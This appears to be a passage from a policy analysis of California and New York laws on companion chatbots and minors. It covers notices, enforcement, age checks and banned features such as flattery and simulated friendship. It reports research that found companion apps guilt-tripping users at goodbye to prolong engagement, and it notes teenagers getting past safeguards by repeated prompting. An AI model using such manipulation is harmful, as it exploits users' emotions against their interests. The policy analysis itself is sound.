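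A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions, and the chatbot's effect fell to 6.3 points. By analogy, a companion app's notice might work better if it told users that the app earns more when they stay longer. Neither New York nor California requires this, and the experiment did not test it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect of such a disclosure may fade as people get used to it.

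Both experiments studied adults in a single short conversation, and neither used a companion app, so the results may not hold for a child or for someone who has become attached to a chatbot over months. Notices could matter most to people who believe a chatbot is human. The Assembly's analysis describes a Belgian man who came to believe this before he died by suicide. An early notice might have helped him.

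Reminders might also do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. A lonely user may already know that the companion is artificial and find it painful to be told again. The argument is plausible, but the paper presents no new data. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026). Operators in New York can choose gentler wording, but they can't delay a reminder for a better moment because the state fixes the schedule.

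California's break reminder, by contrast, is meant to interrupt long use. Research on phones suggests this may work if the interruption is more than a message. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a field experiment with 280 people in which an app made them wait briefly before opening a target app and let them choose not to open it. They opened the target apps 57% less over six weeks. In another study, smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but the effect shrank within two weeks. SB 243 requires only a notification, so a teenager can dismiss it and carry on.

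### What a missed reminder costs

In New York, the attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation and to impose a penalty of up to $15,000 a day. The money goes to a state suicide prevention fund. The attorney general does not have to identify a user who was harmed.

SB 243 relies on injured users for enforcement instead. A person who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can seek a court order, legal fees and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. The act creates no civil penalty for a public authority to collect. California's attorney general could probably still treat a breach as an unlawful business practice under the state's general consumer law, since SB 243 leaves other remedies in place.

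The act doesn't define a "violation", and no court appears to have decided how to count them. Suppose an operator fails to give a known minor two reminders on each of 30 evenings. The minimum damages are $60,000 if each missed reminder counts as a violation, but $1,000 if the whole failure counts as one violation per user. New York's maximum penalty for the same 30 days is $450,000, assuming one penalty a day regardless of how many users the failure affected.

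The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 243 has drawn attention because it might allow large damages claims. TechNet's coalition feared that companies could be liable if a "glitch" stopped a notice due every three hours. But the Assembly Judiciary Committee explained that a missed notice alone would not support a claim, because the user must show real harm, such as self-harm or a diagnosable psychological injury. The committee expected actual losses to exceed $1,000 in almost every valid case.

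The method of counting would still matter in some cases. If the minor in the example needed therapy that cost $8,000, the family would recover $60,000 under the first method and $8,000 under the second. The family would first have to prove that the missing reminders caused the injury, and the operator could cite the experiments in which reminders had no effect. A claim about a missing crisis referral would be easier to make, because the link between the failure and the injury is more direct.

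### Enforcement to December 2026

No lawsuit under either act appears to be public as of early December 2026, although a small claim in a local court could easily go unnoticed. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) lists the requirement to disclose that a chatbot is not human among the laws the office can use, but mentions no case brought under it.

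States have so far sued chatbot companies under older or more general laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under its privacy, consumer protection and data breach laws, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*. The state alleged that the company's design encouraged emotional attachment and that its age checks were easy to bypass, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports. Pennsylvania sued over Emilie under a law against practising medicine without a licence. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). None of them had a companion chatbot law in force at the time.

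Character.AI has since gone bankrupt. James and other attorneys general have asked the bankruptcy court to attach child safety and privacy conditions to any sale, because a buyer could acquire millions of intimate conversations and voice recordings (*New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy*, 2026). US bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits over a company's earlier conduct, so a user whose SB 243 claim predates the filing would probably have to seek payment alongside its other creditors.

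## Age checks and limits on simulated relationships for minors

A chatbot can show every notice that California's SB 243 and New York's Article 47 require and still tell a 15-year-old that it loves them. In 2026 both states passed laws that restrict how chatbots may interact with minors. Operators can't apply special rules to minors without knowing which users are minors, so the new laws also deal with age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age.

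### AB 1064 and the test of capability

California's first attempt was AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that the original bill would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children and required parents' written consent before developers trained a model on a child's data. Governor Newsom vetoed a narrower version, whose restrictions depended on whether a bot was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or other listed conduct.

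The word "capable" makes the standard hard to meet, because a language model can give a different answer each time and a teenager can often get past its safeguards with repeated prompting. Even if an operator cut harmful replies to one in a million, its chatbot would still be capable of giving one.

Newsom called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent", but he wrote in his veto message that the state could not prepare young people for AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". He promised to work on another bill the following year. In 2026, Connecticut adopted a test similar to the bill's, based on what a chatbot is foreseeably capable of doing. A court could narrow such a test by reading "foreseeably" to cover only what a careful operator would expect from ordinary use.

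### What Adam's Law requires

Bauer-Kahan became one of three authors on Adam's Law, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the bill built on a ballot initiative that Common Sense Media and OpenAI had halted in favour of legislation. Its standard for operators is "reasonable measures" against harmful conduct, which mostly avoids the problem of capability.

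Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, they will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone. Under a separate California law, operating systems must ask for the user's age at setup and pass an age bracket to app developers. The law treats a developer that receives the signal as knowing the user's age range, as Eichen and Leong explain. But Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* describes a setup screen where users enter their age voluntarily. A child who enters a false birth year could count as an adult in every app on the phone.

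Websites often receive no age signal from a user's device. Operators must then meet the standard in California's social media law. Draft regulations under that law allow facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else, but not self-declaration. California would therefore accept a birth date entered during phone setup but not one typed into a website. There is some reason to trust the phone's birth date more, because parents often set up their children's phones.

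From 1 July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. If it admits children, it must also apply four default settings, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy:

- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in new ones.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts no more than one hour.
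- A child can spend no more than two hours a day with the operator's companion chatbots.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Parents must also be able to block access entirely for a child under 16. The operator may store old conversations for 16- and 17-year-olds to continue if it does not build a lasting profile from them. These limits address dependence more directly than SB 243's break reminder.

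The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot conduct, including expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so could seriously endanger the child.

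Independent audits begin much later. Existing operators must complete their first by 1 January 2029 and repeat it every two years. The enacted text contains two alternative audit sections, and the second applies if AB 1405, an act on the registration of AI auditors, takes effect by January 2027. California's Secretary of State recorded that act as law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Luka's reported revenue in early 2023 was far below that threshold, so the audits may at first cover general assistants but not Luka's app, the best-known companion app.

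Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". This right to sue covers the crisis protocol, the safeguards and default settings, the AI notices and the fourteen kinds of conduct, but not a failure to check age or carry out an audit. Earlier drafts, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, would have allowed punitive damages and imposed a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk, but legislators removed both provisions.

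### A six-month gap in California

SB 243's rules for minors end before their replacements begin. The first section of Adam's Law deletes the old rules and has no delayed start date, so the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new default settings, notices and conduct rules start on 1 July.

For those six months, neither statute will require operators to tell known minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take a break, or take measures against sexually explicit images. The crisis protocol and the reasonable-person notice will still apply. The age assurance duty is not delayed either, so operators must apparently start determining users' ages six months before most of the rules that depend on them take effect.

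Another bill would have amended the same section to strengthen the limits on sexual content, but the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). Many operators will probably leave their reminders on, since removing them for six months would gain them little. A child an operator failed to protect during the gap would still have to rely on other laws.

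### New York's twelve features

New York's Assembly passed the bill behind Article 48 unanimously in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features", which fall into four groups:

- **Posing as a person.** The chatbot suggests that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, or deceives minors about being a machine. This includes playing a fictional human.
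- **Simulating a relationship.** It claims a personal or professional relationship or the role of an authority figure, presents opinions as its own, makes emotional appeals, flatters the user, or asks unprompted questions about their emotions. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.
- **Remembering personal matters.** It uses health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session.
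- **Causing more direct harm.** It promotes or facilitates self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encourages secrecy or isolation, produces sexually explicit content, or puts engagement ahead of its safety guardrails.

California and New York agree on most of the last group but differ on ordinary friendliness:

| Conduct towards a minor | Adam's Law | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be a friend | Not expressly barred | Barred |
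| Giving a personal opinion | Not barred | Barred |
| Praise | Barred if excessive for the context | Any flattery barred |
| Recalling earlier conversations | Off unless a parent allows it, with an exception for safety | Barred for health and personal matters |
| Long sessions | Limited by default | No limit |

Article 48 also affects adults. Section 1801 lets an operator offer an unsafe feature only under two conditions. The user must not be a "covered minor", meaning someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, and the operator must have confirmed this with an approved age check. A user of unknown age meets the first condition but not the second, so an adult in New York who has not passed an age check must get the same chatbot as a child.

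Until the attorney general's rules are in force, an operator must offer more than one method of checking age. At least one must either work without government identification or let the user remain anonymous to the operator. Self-declaration counts only when users say that they are minors. Section 1801 requires age checks only of operators that offer one of the twelve features, so a company could avoid them by giving everyone the restricted version. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reported more broadly that companies must verify ages.

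Only the attorney general can enforce Article 48, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The bill originally let injured users sue for punitive damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), but the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed does not.

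The text could still change, because New York governors often sign a bill after agreeing on "chapter amendments" with legislators, as WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) describes. The signed bill takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave 1 June.

### "Are you my friend?"

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday evening that they have thought about suicide, and the chatbot gives them a crisis line number. The next evening they open a new conversation and ask, "Are you my friend?" The operator knows the user is 15, and both laws are fully in force.

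In California, the chatbot could probably say it is the child's friend, because Adam's Law does not expressly ban that claim. It could not say that it understands the child better than anyone else or that the child should always come to it when sad. Its memory is off by default, but the law exempts information "necessary to ensure the child's safety", so the chatbot could mention Monday's conversation, ask whether the child is safe and offer the crisis line again.

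In New York, the chatbot could not tell a child that it is their friend. It could reply that it is a computer program and can't be a friend, and suggest talking to someone the child trusts. It could not say that it cares, because that suggests human emotion.

The twelve-hour rule would also stop the chatbot from mentioning Monday's conversation. Despite its name, the rule can apply much sooner, because it covers anything from "any previous user session". Article 48 does not define "session", so a child who closed the app at 8 pm and returned at 9 pm might already have started a new one. The rule bans using the information, not just repeating it to the child, so it may also stop the chatbot's software from considering Monday's message when it scores Tuesday's for risk.

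This would hinder crisis detection. "Are you my friend?" looks harmless without Monday's conversation, as Sewell Setzer's message about coming "home" would have on its own. Article 48 leaves Article 47's duty to detect suicidal thoughts in place, so an operator could argue that it may keep the information for that purpose. That argument is uncertain, because an operator can obey both laws by referring the child on Monday and then not keeping what the child said.

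A human safety team might be able to follow up, since a person reading a flagged conversation is arguably not a "design feature" of the chatbot, but an exception like California's would be much clearer. A safety exception would not defeat the twelve-hour rule's good purpose of stopping a chatbot from using a child's secrets to build a bond.

### Evidence on dependence and guilt

Research gives some support for limiting long use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to use a text or voice version of ChatGPT for four weeks and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

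The evidence on manipulative replies to goodbyes is stronger because researchers experimentally varied the chatbot's messages. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six companion apps. In about two-fifths of them, the chatbot tried a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect.

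The California and New York laws would both restrict a reply such as "You're leaving already? I'll be so lonely", because it claims an emotion and discourages the child from taking a break. "Wait, I have something to show you" is harder to restrict under New York's law because it expresses no emotion and claims no relationship. California's rule against discouraging breaks fits it better.

These studies tested adults, and sending more messages after one goodbye is not the same as being dependent. Yanes cites Common Sense Media's finding that 52% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 use AI companions at least a few times a month. That shows how many teenagers the laws could affect, but researchers would need to follow them over time to learn how many become dependent.

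### Objections

Vague wording is a serious problem for Article 48. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a pupil shows a chatbot an essay and it replies "This is a great opening", that might be flattery or useful feedback. It is also unclear whether a single compliment makes flattery a "design feature". The attorney general can answer these questions in regulations, but operators may have little time to adapt before January. California's wording, which bars praise "disproportionate to the context", is easier to defend.

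Age checks reduce privacy because an adult may have to provide a face scan or an identity document before discussing something intimate. New York requires operators to use this information only for the check and to delete it immediately afterward, unless another law requires them to keep it. This reduces the risk of a leak, but users still have to trust the operator to comply. In both states an operator can avoid the checks by giving everyone the protected version, though adults would then lose features they may value.

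Operators could also argue that the laws violate the constitutional right to free speech. The US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, and New York's ban on opinions looks vulnerable for similar reasons. In 2025 the court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites, but that case concerned material that states may keep from children, which does not include a chatbot's opinion of a film.

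States can reply that they are regulating a product's design, and that a program has no opinions to express. A federal judge in Florida gave this argument some support in May 2025 by declining, at an early stage of Megan Garcia's lawsuit, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. The limits on sexual content and encouragement of suicide seem much safer legally than those on opinions and flattery.

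A further objection is that children could lose something helpful. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that much of the benefit came from feeling heard. Adam's Law still lets a chatbot listen and respond kindly. Article 48 allows less of this, since it bars claims of concern and most follow-up questions about feelings. Supporters of Article 48 could reply that short-term relief is a poor reason to let a child become attached to a product, but existing studies can't settle whether such attachment does more good or harm over several years.

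Finally, federal law could override the states. President Trump has warned them not to regulate AI, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order also called for a federal law that would replace many of them but leave child safety laws in place. An executive order cannot cancel a state law without an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so pre-emption is currently a weaker threat to these two laws than free speech claims.

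### A federal ban and China's draft rules

Some members of Congress want to go further than either state. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require age verification and bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. A ban would avoid disputes over which compliments count as flattery, but it would make the definition of a companion much more important. A broad definition could exclude teenagers from general assistants, which was Newsom's objection to AB 1064.

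China has considered protecting adults from dependence as well. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI that simulates human personality and emotional interaction. Operators would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and intervene if users showed signs of addiction. The draft also barred operators from designing a service to replace users' social lives. The final rules may not have kept all of these provisions.

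Adam's Law and Article 48 give none of these protections to American adults who pass an age check. But the Chinese approach also has a drawback, because an operator can recognise growing dependence only by monitoring how adults feel and behave over time. New York's Article 48 would restrict a chatbot from using such information about anyone who had not yet proved they were an adult.
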